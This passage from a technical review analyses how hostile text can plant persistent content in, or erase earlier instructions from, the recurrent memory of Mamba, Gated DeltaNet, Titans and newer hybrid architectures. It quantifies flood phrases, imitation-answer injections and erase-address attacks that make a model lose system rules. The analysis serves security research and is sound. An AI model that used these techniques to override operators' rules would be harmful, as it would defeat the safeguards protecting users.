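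A wipe also clears only one head's memory, because each head has its own gate. The cleared head still receives input from the layers below, whose memories may hold the planted content and may pass it up again.

*TNT* (Li, Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method for Titans-like models that divides memory in this way. A fine-grained "local" memory resets to a learned starting state at fixed intervals, while a "global" memory carries on through the whole text and updates in chunks of 2,048 tokens or more. The model adds the outputs of both memories. Suppose, for illustration, that the local memory resets every 512 tokens and a hostile token arrives at position 100. The local memory loses its content at token 512, but the content becomes readable again at token 2,048, when the global memory's first update takes effect. The published equations leave out momentum, so they do not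 show whether a local reset would also clear a momentum buffer.

### Retrieved content that the layer writes again

In the "memory as a context" version of Titans, attention processes new text together with what the memory retrieves for it, and the layer writes the output back into the memory. Planted content that matches the new text can therefore be retrieved and written into the memory again.

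Passing through attention refreshes the planted content only if attention, or the normalisation around it, restores a faded value to nearer its full size. If attention outputs exactly what the memory already returns, there is no surprise, so nothing is added. Behrouz and colleagues leave out the details of normalisation, so we can't tell from the paper alone whether the content is refreshed.

In a rough calculation with a retention factor of 0.99 and segments of 128 tokens, 28% of an implant survives each segment, and about three millionths remain after ten segments. But if one token at the end of each segment carries the implant's key and full-size value, and its write corrects a tenth of the error in the stored value, the implant never disappears. It settles into a cycle, reaching 13% of full size after each rewrite and falling to 4% before the next.

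The loop can also restore planted content after a wipe. The layer retrieves from the memory before updating it, so a wipe during the update doesn't remove the copy that has already gone into attention. If the layer measures surprise against the emptied memory, that copy is surprising when it returns, and the layer writes it at full strength. If the layer measures surprise against the memory as it stood at the start of the chunk, the copy still produces no surprise, and the planted content stays erased.

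Behrouz and colleagues see the attention step as a filter that helps the memory store only useful information. The filter may well screen out an implant unrelated to the current segment, but it is least likely to drop one on the same subject, which is the kind the query retrieves.

The recall scores only weakly support refreshing. On the hardest of the three hidden-item tests in the Titans paper, at 16,000 tokens, memory as a context retrieved 95.2% of items. The gated variant, which writes the input directly and doesn't feed its answers back, retrieved 88.2%, and the memory alone retrieved 80.6%. But on the test with hidden numbers, the gated variant did slightly better, with 98.6% against 97.4%. The variants' attention also divides the text differently, so the scores don't isolate the effect of feeding answers back, and nobody seems to have tested that effect with planted text.

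### The model's own words

A model reads every token it generates, so if an implant leads it to state a false door code, the layer writes that code into memory again. This does not require a momentum buffer and applies equally to Gated DeltaNet. An implant that has faded to 5% of its original size rises to 52.5% if the model repeats it once under the same key at a write strength of 0.5. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the repeated words would appear in a different context and have a somewhat different key. Wiping the memory between the attack and the answer prevents this, but a wipe after the answer may have to remove two copies, the more recent of which came from the answer.

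*Langchain Neural Memory Retriever*, a small open-source project, attaches a Titans memory to a document search tool. Its example configuration updates the memory with both the retrieved documents and the language model's output. The tool also keeps recent context as text in a separate database. Clearing the Titans memory does not clear that database, so the next search can return a hostile passage stored there.

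### Attention layers still hold the hostile tokens

In the hybrid models now in wide use, the attention layers are probably the most important route for planted content to return. Wiping the recurrent memory leaves the attention layers' stored keys and values intact. When a later query matches the hostile tokens, an attention layer adds their content to the signal. The recurrent layers above it then compute new keys and values from that signal and write them to their own memory.

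How long a model can still read the hostile page depends on its type of attention. The hybrids of Yang and colleagues and two of the three Titans variants use a sliding window, which limits each attention layer to a fixed number of recent tokens. Full attention, as in Qwen3.8, can read the page for the rest of the session. The sparse attention in Qwen4 reads it only when the indexer selects it.

The same route can restore the user's instruction after a wipe, which is one reason to build hybrids. But it may not reliably restore either the instruction or the planted content. In small noise tests on Qwen3.5, the attention layers failed to repair a disturbed signal, though those tests did not involve a wipe. How much planted content attention would put back into a cleared memory has not been measured.

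### What public code saves and clears

An operator who resets or saves a Titans memory has two things to handle. Suppose a session ends five tokens after a hostile one, again with a carry-over gate of 0.9 and no decay. The next session then starts and ends up with these amounts of the hostile write:

| Memory | Buffer | At the start | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 4.69 | 10.00 |
| cleared | kept | 0 | 5.31 |
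| kept | cleared | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| cleared | cleared | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the dangerous case, because inspecting the memory at the start of the session would reveal nothing. But a typical session ends with the model's answer, and after a 50-token answer the buffer would hold only about 0.5% of an earlier hostile write. The buffer leaks mostly the answer itself, which matters if the next session belongs to another user.

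No official code settles how Titans should handle this. Behrouz and colleagues wrote that they intended to release theirs, and Di Nepi and colleagues, who listed the gaps they had to fill without it, do not discuss saving or resetting the buffer. Unofficial versions differ:

- PyPI's *titans pytorch* returns a memory state along with each output, which leaves the caller to decide whether the next text continues from it. The short usage example does not show whether that state includes the buffer.
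- *Langchain Neural Memory Retriever*, which builds on that package, switches momentum on and offers one function to save the state and another to load it. Its instructions do not specify what the saved state contains.
- ryancinsight (2026), in *Refactor TitansMAG forward logic and fix memory state handling*, proposes a reset at the start of every call, because the memory had been persisting from one training batch to the next. The description mentions only the memory. However, the proposal adds a test that runs the same input twice and requires identical outputs, and a leftover buffer would normally make that test fail.
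- Hugging Face's *Gemma3MoOLET / otitans_memory.py* has a function that wipes the memory for a new session. What it calls momentum appears to be a multiplier on the memory itself, in which case there is no second store to forget. But the code registers the memory as part of the model, and PyTorch by default saves such data with the weights. Anyone who saves the model after use, without wiping it first, also saves what it has read.

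These are hobby projects, so they are weak evidence of how a company would run such a model. But they show that leftover memory is an ordinary programming error. The ryancinsight project had this error with no attacker involved, and its author described it as a threat to training, not to security.

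## How an input can make the memory discard earlier content

A low retention factor clears the memory of everything it holds, so an attacker who can lower it can do harm without planting anything. For example, if an assistant's instructions include a rule against sending files outside the company and the memory loses that rule, the assistant is more likely to comply with a later request to send one.

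### A gate that reads only the text

Gated DeltaNet uses Mamba-2's formula for its retention factor, as Yang and colleagues note. For each head it is

a = exp(−λ · ln(1 + eᶻ))

z is the dot product of the current token's vector with trained weights, plus a trained constant, and λ is a trained positive number. When λ = 1, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + eᶻ), which is 0.99 at z = −4.6, 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.01 at z = 4.6. After training, only the token can change z, as with the write strength.

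The designers intended the input to control what the memory discards. In *Mamba*, the paper on Mamba-2's predecessor, Gu and Dao (2023) describe resetting the state at the boundary between two documents as one benefit of input-dependent gates. They also tested these gates on a task where the model has to copy out tokens scattered at random among filler. A layer with input-dependent gates scored 97.0%, compared with 18.3% for one with fixed dynamics. Making the gates independent of the input would stop an attacker from controlling them, but the model would also lose most of this ability.

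In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) measured how much recall depends on these gates. They gave two Mamba-2 models a name to look for, showed them a phone book of 150 or 400 entries, and then asked for that person's number. Adding one word to mark the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. They then copied the gate values for just the ten digits of the number from the marked run into the unmarked run, and accuracy rose almost to the marked level. The reverse swap lowered it to the unmarked level.

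The gates also responded to nearby words in earlier layers than to distant ones. With the marker, the model's internal signal distinguished the right entry from the others after one or two layers. Without it, the signal needed nearly ten layers, and the gates lagged it by several more. Gates in the early layers therefore hardly reflect an instruction from hundreds of tokens earlier. This favours an attacker, whose wording sits right next to the tokens the attacker wants to affect, while the user's warning may be far away. However, Yarden and colleagues changed how strongly the models wrote the digits, and did not test whether later text could erase them.

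### Short floods and long floods

The fraction of old content that survives a stretch of text is the product of that text's retention factors. Cutting it to 1% takes 7 tokens at a retention factor of 0.5, 44 at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. A single token at 0.5 removes as much old content as 69 tokens at 0.99.

An attacker can therefore use a short input that pushes the retention factor far below its usual level, or a long one that relies on ordinary decay. A short flood needs the right wording. A long flood needs only length, and a tedious but honest document of the same size would do as much damage. (Both differ from crowding, in which overlapping new pairs bury old ones without shrinking them.)

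*Sessa* (2026) states that old content in Mamba survives a long flood only if the time step Δ, which Mamba computes from each token, stays near zero throughout. Δ corresponds to ln(1 + eᶻ) in the formula above. If its average stays above a fixed level c, at most e^(−λcn) of the old content remains after n tokens. Even if λc is only 0.001, at most about 0.005% remains after 10,000 tokens.

A short flood does the most damage in heads that forget slowly. Li, Lou and Li measured a half-life of 24 tokens in a typical head of Qwen3.8-27B, which means the head loses 99% of its contents in about 160 tokens of ordinary text. A flood adds little there, because the user's instructions would soon have faded anyway. A head with a half-life of 1,000 tokens takes about 6,600 tokens of ordinary text to lose as much, so a phrase that empties it in seven tokens removes instructions that would otherwise have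 lasted much longer.

System instructions and access rules are usually the oldest content in the memory. Suppose a rule sits 2,000 tokens back in that slow head, where a quarter of it remains. A hostile request that arrives now at full strength outweighs the rule by 4 to 1. If the attacker places seven tokens with a retention factor of 0.5 just before the request, they weaken the rule but not the request, and the ratio rises to 512 to 1.

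### The contraction argument

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, by Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, argues that a suitable phrase can always overwrite most of a Mamba layer's state. Write the update as Mₜ = aₜMₜ₋₁ + wₜ, where wₜ is whatever token t adds to the memory. The argument then has four steps:

1. Take a set of tokens whose retention factors are all at most some number ρ below 1.
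2. Build a phrase of L tokens from that set. What remains of the old state is at most ρᴸ times its former size.
3. The rest of the new state is the sum of the phrase's own writes. Later tokens shrink the earlier writes, but nothing has yet shrunk the last one. Choose as the last token the one with the largest write in the set, and call the size of that write m.
4. Make the phrase long enough that ρᴸ times the old state's size is less than m. The last write alone then outweighs everything that remains of the old state.

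If the old state is 100 times as large as m, the phrase needs 7 tokens at ρ = 0.5 and 459 at ρ = 0.99.

The argument extends to Mamba-2 almost unchanged. In the original Mamba, each coordinate of the state has its own retention factor, and ρ has to bound the largest of them. In Mamba-2, each head has one retention factor for its whole state, so a single low value erases every coordinate in that head at once. But an attacker has to lower the factors of many heads with the same words.

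The proof shows that a long enough phrase can make the memory discard earlier content, but it doesn't show that a short phrase can. Every retention factor in Mamba-2 is below 1, so any text satisfies the proof's first step, but at ρ = 0.9999 the phrase would need about 46,000 tokens. The practical danger therefore depends on how low real words can push the retention factors.

The proof also compares sizes and doesn't show whether the model's answers change. If a layer normalises its output, the model loses the old content only when later writes compete with it for the same query.

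Very short phrases can do what the proof describes, at least in the first layer. Le Mercier and colleagues found six-token nonsense strings that left the first layer's state pointing in almost the same direction whether or not a text had come before them (cosine similarity 0.997).

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) contains the only published measurement of the retention factor itself under attack. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, an attacker with full access to the weights lowered the average factor from 0.98 to 0.32, and accuracy fell from 72.3% to 19.8%. At 0.32, the memory loses 99% of its old content within five tokens.

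Other results give reason to treat these figures with caution. In another of Bonetto's experiments, capping the factor at 0.99 in every layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%. That is hard to reconcile with an ordinary average of 0.98, or with the 19.8% that survived at 0.32. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, prompts with shuffled words lowered the average by only 0.0009, although those prompts may have been a weaker attack.

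### What the phrases did to Mamba

Le Mercier and colleagues built a benchmark called RoBench-25 to test whether such phrases make a model forget. It contains 120 abstracts, averaging 261 tokens, of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The abstracts were too recent to be in the models' training data. Each comes with one true and one false statement that a reader could judge only from the abstract.

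The model reads one target abstract, then one of seven hostile phrases, then up to six unrelated abstracts, and finally judges the two statements. The hostile phrases are plain sentences that an ordinary user could write without access to the model. Some prompts also open with a warning to ignore any instruction to forget, or end with a reminder to recall the target abstract. The score is 0 for guessing or worse and 1 for a perfect result.

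Without a hostile phrase, warning or reminder, Mamba-2.8B got 149 of 240 answers right, compared with 120 for guessing, which gave it a score of 0.242. The hostile phrases lowered its score by 62% on average, to about 0.09, or 131 right answers. When Le Mercier and colleagues pooled all four combinations of warning and reminder, five of the seven phrases significantly reduced accuracy, by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. The other two reduced it by less than 2 points each.

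The effect is real but modest, in a model that remembered little to begin with. The comparisons with transformers are also imperfect. None of the phrases affected SmolLM3, a transformer with 3 billion parameters, but SmolLM3 was trained to follow instructions and Mamba-2.8B was not. Pythia-2.8B is a closer match because it has the same size and training data as Mamba-2.8B, but it scored only 0.033 without any attack. That score had little room to fall, so we can't tell from its results whether attention protects against these phrases.

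An earlier version of the paper reported that one phrase reduced Mamba's score to zero. This happened because a fault in the scoring script cut the first letter off each answer, so "True" became "rue" and counted as wrong. With the fault corrected, accuracy was 59.7% with the phrase and 61.5% without it. The same truncation had occurred with three transformers and with a harmless control sentence.

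### Do the phrases erase the memory?

Le Mercier and colleagues attribute the damage to the phrases overwriting the recurrent state, but several of their own results complicate this explanation. They also optimised phrases specifically to overwrite the first layer's state, which these phrases did almost perfectly, yet most hurt recall less than the plain sentences did. They argue that overwriting the first layer is necessary but not sufficient, and that a second stage in the middle of the network completes the damage.

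Their evidence for the second stage is the size of the output from blocks 28 to 37, measured just after the phrase. In block 29, larger outputs went with lower scores, with a correlation of −0.97 across the seven phrases and the clean prompt. The same group's detector, *CLASP* (2026), builds on this finding.

The correlation appears to depend on the faulty zero, because recalculating it from the published figures gives −0.97 only if the wrongly scored phrase keeps that score. That phrase produced the largest output but did almost no harm. Correcting its average score to about 0.19 weakens the correlation to roughly −0.5, while leaving the phrase out gives −0.94. The pattern may therefore be real for most phrases, but a large output in block 29 doesn't reliably mean that the model has forgotten anything. The output's size is also only an indirect sign of what the memory still holds.

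The form of the phrases mattered more than their wording. In a further search on Mamba, the most damaging phrase imitated an answer by the model and stated that the content above was gone. It lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. A version stating instead that the content was safe and remained in memory lowered it by 5.4 points, a difference of five answers out of 240. The paper acknowledges that most of the effect comes from imitating an answer, not from the instruction to forget.

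This result counts against the model following an instruction to forget, but it is compatible with driven decay. An answer normally marks the end of an exchange, and Gu and Dao intended the gates to reset at such boundaries. But the same result would appear if the memory were intact and the model treated the following questions as being about something else. Measuring the gates during these phrases would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such measurements.

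A phrase containing the end-of-document marker caused the most striking failure, reducing Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, from a nearly perfect score to zero. It also reduced Pythia, a transformer, to zero. This suggests that recurrence is not the cause, but Pythia's score was already so close to zero that the drop is weak evidence. The authors reply that the marker is a special case, that the instruction-tuned transformers they tested resisted it, and that they base their main claim on phrases without it.

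The scoring fault is another possible explanation for the marker's effect. The script removed special markers from the text before cutting off the prompt by length, so if a prompt contained one, the script would also have cut off the start of the model's answer. The authors list the marker's zero score on Mamba as an artefact of this fault. Jamba's zero may have the same cause.

### Mamba-2 and the hybrids

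The results for newer designs are mixed. The scores for Mamba-2 and Nemotron below come from prompts with the reminder, and those for the other two models from prompts without it:

| Model | Layers | Clean score | With the seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | recurrent only | 0.242 | about 0.09 on average |
| Mamba-2-2.7B | recurrent only | 0.117 | 0.058 to 0.267 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 23 Mamba-2, 6 attention | 0.892 | 0.683 to 1.000 |
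| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 7 Mamba to 1 attention | 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |

Mamba-2 scored slightly higher with the phrases, at 0.133 on average, than without them. Le Mercier and colleagues then used another AI model to search for stronger phrases, and 37 of the 95 they tried reduced Mamba-2's score to zero. Losing 14 answers is enough to do this, because the clean score of 0.117 means only 134 right answers out of 240. So many zeros are unlikely to be luck, even though the search repeatedly tried variants of phrases that had worked. The Mamba-2 results are consistent with the contraction argument, but the measured loss is about as small as Mamba's.

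Six of the seven phrases left Nemotron at or above its clean score. The seventh lowered it from 0.892 to 0.683, or about 25 fewer correct answers. The faulty script had given Mamba a score of zero with this same phrase. With correct scoring, the phrase barely affected Mamba, and Mamba-2 scored higher with it than without it. If all three models failed by the same mechanism, we would expect more overlap in the phrases that harm them.

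The simple phrases didn't affect Jamba's recall at all. The authors therefore tested whether they make Jamba more vulnerable to prompt injection, where a document contains instructions that the model follows in place of the user's. They used three tasks from an existing benchmark and placed different kinds of text before the injected instruction. These are the average rates of success for the attacker:

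| Text before the injected instruction | Jamba | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Formatting characters | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| Request to ignore what came before | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| Imitation of a finished answer | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All three combined | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

Jamba's rate rises from 0.490 to 0.743 with the combined text, while the rate falls for the larger Llama model, a pure transformer. Le Mercier and colleagues describe this as clean evidence of a weakness specific to recurrent models. But they also explain that the fall comes from the request to ignore earlier text, which makes the larger Llama more likely to reject the injection. The imitation answer, which worked best against Mamba's memory, multiplies the attacker's success by 1.46 on its own for both Jamba and the larger Llama. Attention-only models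 have no recurrent state to overwrite, so overwriting cannot explain all of the imitation answer's effect. The difference in design may still matter, because the imitation answer did not affect the smaller Llama model.

Jamba is the most vulnerable of the three models with or without the added text. The models differ in size, training and design, so comparing them can't establish which difference makes Jamba more vulnerable.

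### What carries over to Gated DeltaNet

The contraction argument also applies to Gated DeltaNet. The delta rule's erasure cannot enlarge old content, so at most a fraction ρᴸ of the old state survives a phrase of L tokens. The same bound holds for Olmo Hybrid, whose doubled write strength can reverse the sign of old content but not increase its size.

An attacker might also try to overwrite old content faster. In a head with 128-dimensional keys, 128 tokens at full write strength, with keys at right angles to each other, would replace everything even if the retention factor stayed at 1. With random keys at the same strength, it would take about 590 tokens to cut an old answer to 1% of its original size. Ordinary text takes about 1,300 tokens if its keys are random and it writes at the mean strength that Kozyrev and Maiboroda measured. Raising the write strength alone therefore only about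 doubles the speed of erasure. A much faster attack needs keys that are spread more evenly than random ones, and nobody has shown that readable text can produce them.

Gated DeltaNet controls forgetting and writing separately. In Mamba, the same time step controls both, so a token that resets the memory also fills it with its own content. To do the same in Gated DeltaNet, an attacker has to find words that both lower the retention factor and raise the write strength, because lowering the retention factor alone only erases earlier content.

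How much an attacker can make a slow head forget depends on why the head is slow. A head with λ = 1 is slow if its z is usually very low. At z = −7.3 its half-life is 1,000 tokens, but text that raises z to 0 cuts its retention factor to 0.5. A head with λ = 0.001 has the same half-life at z = 0, and even a z of 10 lowers its retention factor only to 0.99. Li, Lou and Li found that the trained weights alone largely predict which heads are slow, but this would be true with either cause. Qwen's open weights include the value of λ for every head, so anyone could check which slow heads an input can easily make forget.

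Kimi Linear has a separate retention factor for each dimension, so it resembles the original Mamba more than Mamba-2. Content along one dimension survives if that dimension's factor stays near 1, even when the rest of the head is erased. An attacker therefore has to lower more factors to erase the whole head, but could also remove one kind of content and leave the rest.

Attention may protect the Qwen hybrids at least as well as it protected Jamba, since a quarter of their layers use attention, compared with an eighth of Jamba's. But RoBench-25 in its current form would be too easy for them. Seven abstracts come to about 1,800 tokens, and even the sparse attention in Qwen4 can select 2,048 tokens for each query. The model could therefore attend to nearly the whole prompt and answer correctly with an empty recurrent memory. The benchmark can build prompts of up to about 32,000 tokens, which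 would be more informative.

### What changes in Titans

In Titans, a flood favours recent content over old content, as a wipe does, and on a hostile page the recent content is the attacker's own text. If seven tokens hold the retention factor at 0.5 and the carry-over gate stays at 0.9, an old instruction falls to 0.8% of its size in the memory, while content written by the token just before the flood ends at 107% of its initial size.

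The contraction argument is weaker for a memory with several layers, because its state doesn't separate neatly into old content and new writes. Later gradient steps could even increase the old content's effect.

Decay alone could act faster in a deep memory than in a matrix. If a memory has two layers in sequence, and scaling the activation function's input scales its output by the same factor, then shrinking both layers' weights to 10% shrinks the memory's output to 1%. At a retention factor of 0.9, this takes 22 tokens, half as many as a matrix needs for the same reduction. A different activation function or a shortcut around the layers would change that figure.

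Titans also has what Behrouz and colleagues call persistent memory, a set of trained vectors that the model places before its input and that stay fixed after training. No input text can erase these vectors, but they hold general knowledge about the task, not the rules a company writes into its system instructions. Those rules enter as ordinary tokens, so the memory can lose them like any others.

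### No direct test on current hybrids

No published study appears to have tried these attacks on Gated DeltaNet, Titans or a Kimi-type hybrid. Le Mercier and colleagues say the next step is to extend their work to model families beyond Mamba and Mamba-2.

Researchers could run a first test on Qwen's open models without a benchmark. They would feed a model a hostile phrase, a harmless phrase of the same form, and ordinary text of the same length, and record every head's retention factor at each token. Multiplying a head's factors across an input gives the exact share of old content that survives decay in that head. If the slow heads keep about as much old content after the hostile phrase as after ordinary text, any loss of recall must come from overwriting or from how the model interprets the phrase. If they keep much less, a second run with the retention factors held at their ordinary values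 would show whether recall recovers.

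## Newer rules that separate forgetting from writing

A short flood can empty a Gated DeltaNet head because a single retention factor governs everything the head holds. Several newer designs divide that control more finely, and others change how long a token's write continues. Their designers built and tested them for accuracy and speed, and none of the experiments described here involved an attacker. This section therefore infers the effects on implants and floods from the equations, or from recall tests with harmless hidden items.

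### Kimi Delta Attention: one retention factor per channel

Each entry of a key is called a channel. Kimi Delta Attention, the layer in Kimi Linear, gives every channel its own retention factor:

M̄ₜ = Mₜ₋₁Dₜ

Mₜ = M̄ₜ + βₜ(vₜ − M̄ₜkₜ)kₜᵀ

D is the diagonal matrix of the factors, and M̄ is the memory after decay. If all the factors are equal, this is the gated delta rule.

Suppose an implant has the key (0.6, 0.8), and seven tokens each set the first channel's factor to 0.5 and leave the second's at 1. The first channel keeps 0.8% of its content, but a query for the implant's key still returns 0.6² × 0.008 + 0.8² × 1, or 64% of the planted value. In Gated DeltaNet, seven tokens at 0.5 would leave 0.8% of the planted value. A user's rule gets the same protection if its key lies mostly in the second channel, but no protection if its key lies entirely in the first.

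The surviving share of an implant is an average over the channels, weighted by the squares of the key's entries, so the channels that decay most slowly determine how long the implant lasts. For example, if a key is spread evenly over 128 channels, 16 with a decay factor of 0.999 per token and the rest with 0.97, decay leaves 7.7% of the implant after 480 tokens. If every channel had a factor of 0.97, less than a millionth would remain.

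### Gated DeltaNet-2: separate gates for erasing and writing

As Cerruti and colleagues point out, Kimi Delta Attention still uses one number, β, to decide both how much old content to remove and how much new content to store. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, replace it with two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The erase gate b has one entry per key channel, and the write gate w has one per value channel:

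Mₜ = M̄ₜ + (wₜ⊙vₜ − M̄ₜ(bₜ⊙kₜ))kₜᵀ

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose the memory returns (2, 1) for the door, and a token arrives with the door's key and the value (0, 5). If every entry of both gates is 0.5, the memory then returns (1, 3) for the door, as under the delta rule. If every entry of the erase gate is 1 and every entry of the write gate is 0, it returns (0, 0). An attacker can therefore use a token to empty an address without writing anything there. Gated DeltaNet allows this too, but only if the token's value is close to zero.

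An erase gate that differs between channels can also make entries under keys at right angles affect each other, which does not happen under the plain delta rule. Suppose an implant holds (0, 5) under the key (0.8, −0.6), and the user then states the door code (2, 1) under the key (0.6, 0.8), which is at right angles to the implant's key. If the erase gate is (1, 0) and the write gate is fully open, the layer subtracts 0.48 times the implant's value from the new entry. The memory then returns (2, −1.4) for the door instead of (2, 1).

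For the same reason, an edit can enlarge the old contents by up to 15% per token, whereas the contraction argument assumed that erasing never enlarges them. In Gated DeltaNet-2, a long enough phrase is therefore guaranteed to displace the old state only if every channel's retention factor stays below about 0.87. Ordinary text may still clear the memory at higher factors, but the argument no longer proves that it will.

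Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained all three designs with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. These are the percentages of hidden items that the models without attention layers retrieved:

| Hidden item | Filler | Tokens | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention | Gated DeltaNet-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | repetitive | 8,000 | 97.6 | 70.6 | 97.8 |
| Number | essays | 4,000 | 87.2 | 89.0 | 93.0 |
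| Number | essays | 8,000 | 32.0 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| Long identifier | essays | 2,000 | 54.2 | 63.2 | 89.8 |
| Long identifier | essays | 4,000 | 60.6 | 26.2 | 31.8 |
| One of several numbers | essays | 4,000 | 27.8 | 28.0 | 37.8 |

Separate channels do not always make a planted item last longer. In repetitive filler, Kimi Delta Attention lost far more passkeys than Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet-2 retrieved the most in five of the six rows, so a planted item would probably stay readable longest under that rule. The exception is suspicious because Gated DeltaNet's score for long identifiers rises when the text doubles in length.

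The delta correction contributes much of this. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a version that adds new content without first reading the memory, retrieval of long identifiers at 2,000 tokens fell from 89.8% to 72.1%. In their comparison of hybrids with 31.6 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 62.7% across knowledge, code, mathematics and reasoning tests, and Kimi Delta Attention averaged 61.3%. None of those tests involves finding an item hidden in a long text.

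Their smaller hybrids, which combine a recurrent layer with attention over the latest 2,000 tokens, did worse on passkeys than the purely recurrent models. At 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 100% as a purely recurrent model but 55.2% as a hybrid, and Gated DeltaNet scored 100% and 47.2%. At 8,000 tokens, the hybrids scored between 22% and 28%. These scores roughly match the share of the text that the attention window covers, which is half at 4,000 tokens and a quarter at 8,000. If the passkeys were spread evenly through the text, the hybrids retrieved almost nothing from beyond the window. They had apparently learned to rely on attention and to leave such items out of the recurrent memory, or at least not to read them from it. How long an implant lasts in a hybrid may therefore depend as much on the attention window as on the update rule.

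### Erase-then-Delta Attention: erasing at another address

Gated DeltaNet-2 separates how strongly a token erases from how strongly it writes, but both still happen at the token's own key. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, add a second address, e, from which the layer removes content before it writes:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁Dₜ(I − γₜeₜeₜᵀ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The layer computes both the erase address and the erase strength γ from the current token. Suppose the memory holds the door code (2, 1) under the key (1, 0, 0) and an implant (0, 5) under (0, 1, 0). When a token with the key (0, 0, 1) arrives, the layer erases at (0, 1, 0) with γ = 0.9 and writes the token's value at (0, 0, 1). The implant shrinks to (0, 0.5) and the door code stays intact, a selective removal that a single retention factor cannot provide.

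A hostile token can erase the user's content in the same way. If its erase address is (1, 0, 0), the door code shrinks to (0.2, 0.1) and nothing else changes. The attacker doesn't need to flood the memory, which would also weaken the attacker's own text, or replace the door code with a false one. A sentence such as "the earlier code no longer applies" could plausibly trigger the erasure, since Li and colleagues designed the erase step for corrected facts and changes of context.

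A second address also speeds up bulk erasure. If both strengths are 1 and all addresses are at right angles to each other, 64 tokens can empty a head with 128 channels, while the delta rule alone needs 128 tokens. With random addresses, cutting an old answer to 1% takes about 295 tokens instead of 590.

Li and colleagues measured how trained models divide their gate strength between decay, correction at the current key and erasure at the second address. Overall, each accounts for about a third. In heads that keep at least 90% of their contents per token on average, erasure at the second address accounts for 69.1%. These figures describe gate settings, not how much content is removed. Those heads include the ones where an old rule would otherwise last longest, so an attacker who wants to delete such a rule would probably target the gate that controls erasure at the second address.

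On ordinary text, the erasures changed what the memory was currently returning by 6.4% on average, compared with 14.3% when Li and colleagues substituted random addresses. The trained model therefore avoids erasing content it is using at that moment. A safety rule that matters only later may not be protected, because the test measured only the memory's current output.

Li and colleagues also keep every retention factor in the memory above e⁻⁵ (about 0.0067), and report the same lower limit for Kimi Delta Attention. The limit keeps the arithmetic within the range of 16-bit numbers. One token therefore can't erase the memory completely through decay, but two tokens at the limit leave only about 0.005% of what was stored, so the limit does little to stop a flood.

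The models came in two sizes, one with 2.5 billion parameters and one with 25 billion, of which 2.8 billion were active at a time. Both sizes had three recurrent layers for every full-attention layer. Erase-then-Delta Attention had the best average on general benchmarks at both sizes. According to the abstract, it also had the best long-context results from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, but according to the body of the paper, it led only up to 16,000 and scored close to the other designs beyond that. Kimi Delta Attention did better than Erase-then-Delta Attention in a direct test of whether old values could still be read back from their original keys. An implant, like anything else in memory, may therefore fade sooner under Erase-then-Delta Attention.

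### Sparse Delta Memory: most of the memory stays untouched

Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Delta Memory*, enlarge the memory instead. Theirs is a table with a very large number of slots, each of which holds a vector. A token selects 64 slots for writing, and only those slots decay or change:

M[i] ← aₜM[i] + βₜkₜ[i](vₜ − ṽₜ) for each selected slot i

Here kₜ[i] is the token's weight on slot i, and ṽₜ is the value the selected slots return for the current key after decay. The other slots do not change.

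Suppose an implant occupies two slots equally, and a later token with a retention factor of 0.01 selects one of them. About half of the implant is left, and it stays that size through any amount of text that selects other slots.

Decay in this design depends on how often tokens return to a slot. By the paper's formula, each head has 57,600 slots in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 230,400 in the 8-billion-parameter model. If tokens chose slots at random, each slot would be chosen about once in 900 tokens in the smaller model and once in 3,600 in the larger. A retention factor of 0.97 halves an implant in about 23 tokens in Gated DeltaNet. Here, the same factor would take roughly 20,000 tokens in the smaller model and 82,000 in the larger. Real text favours some slots over others, so an implant in a rarely used slot would last longer.

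A flood has the same difficulty reaching legitimate content. Seven tokens can touch at most 448 slots in a head, under 1% of the smaller model's total, however much they lower the retention factor. Emptying every slot would take at least 900 tokens, even if no two of them selected the same slot. To delete a particular rule, an attacker has to write text that selects that rule's slots. Using words similar to those in the rule seems the most likely way to do that.

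Cabannes and colleagues also train the initial contents of the slots, so the memory holds knowledge from training alongside what the model reads. This raised the smaller model's average on general tests from 37.3% to 38.5%. Hostile text can therefore damage some of what the model learned in training until the state is discarded. To reset this memory, an operator has to restore the trained contents, because filling the slots with zeros would delete that knowledge too.

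The recall results are consistent with a memory that keeps isolated items for a long time. Cabannes and colleagues averaged scores over texts of 4,000 to 131,000 tokens. At 8 billion parameters, Sparse Delta Memory retrieved 71.5% of numbers hidden in essays and 74.9% of long identifiers, compared with 45.1% and 32.6% for Gated DeltaNet. These models are hybrids too, but their attention layers cover only the latest 128 tokens. Cabannes and colleagues chose such a short window to avoid harmful competition between the two kinds of layer, which supports the explanation for the NVIDIA hybrids' poor recall.

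The same model still does poorly when many similar pairs compete with the right one, scoring 4.7% on a test where full attention scored 58.0%. In a separate experiment, making the keys as distinct as possible raised accuracy about tenfold, so collisions between slots cause part of the failure. An attacker could therefore make a rule hard to read, without erasing it, by surrounding it with near-copies.

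### Carry-over without a momentum buffer

None of these four designs has a momentum buffer, but a token can influence several writes without one. *One Token, Many Lessons* (Song and Chen, 2026) replaces the fixed-weight short convolution on keys and values with a small attention step over the latest four tokens. A token that gets a high attention weight can dominate up to four successive writes.

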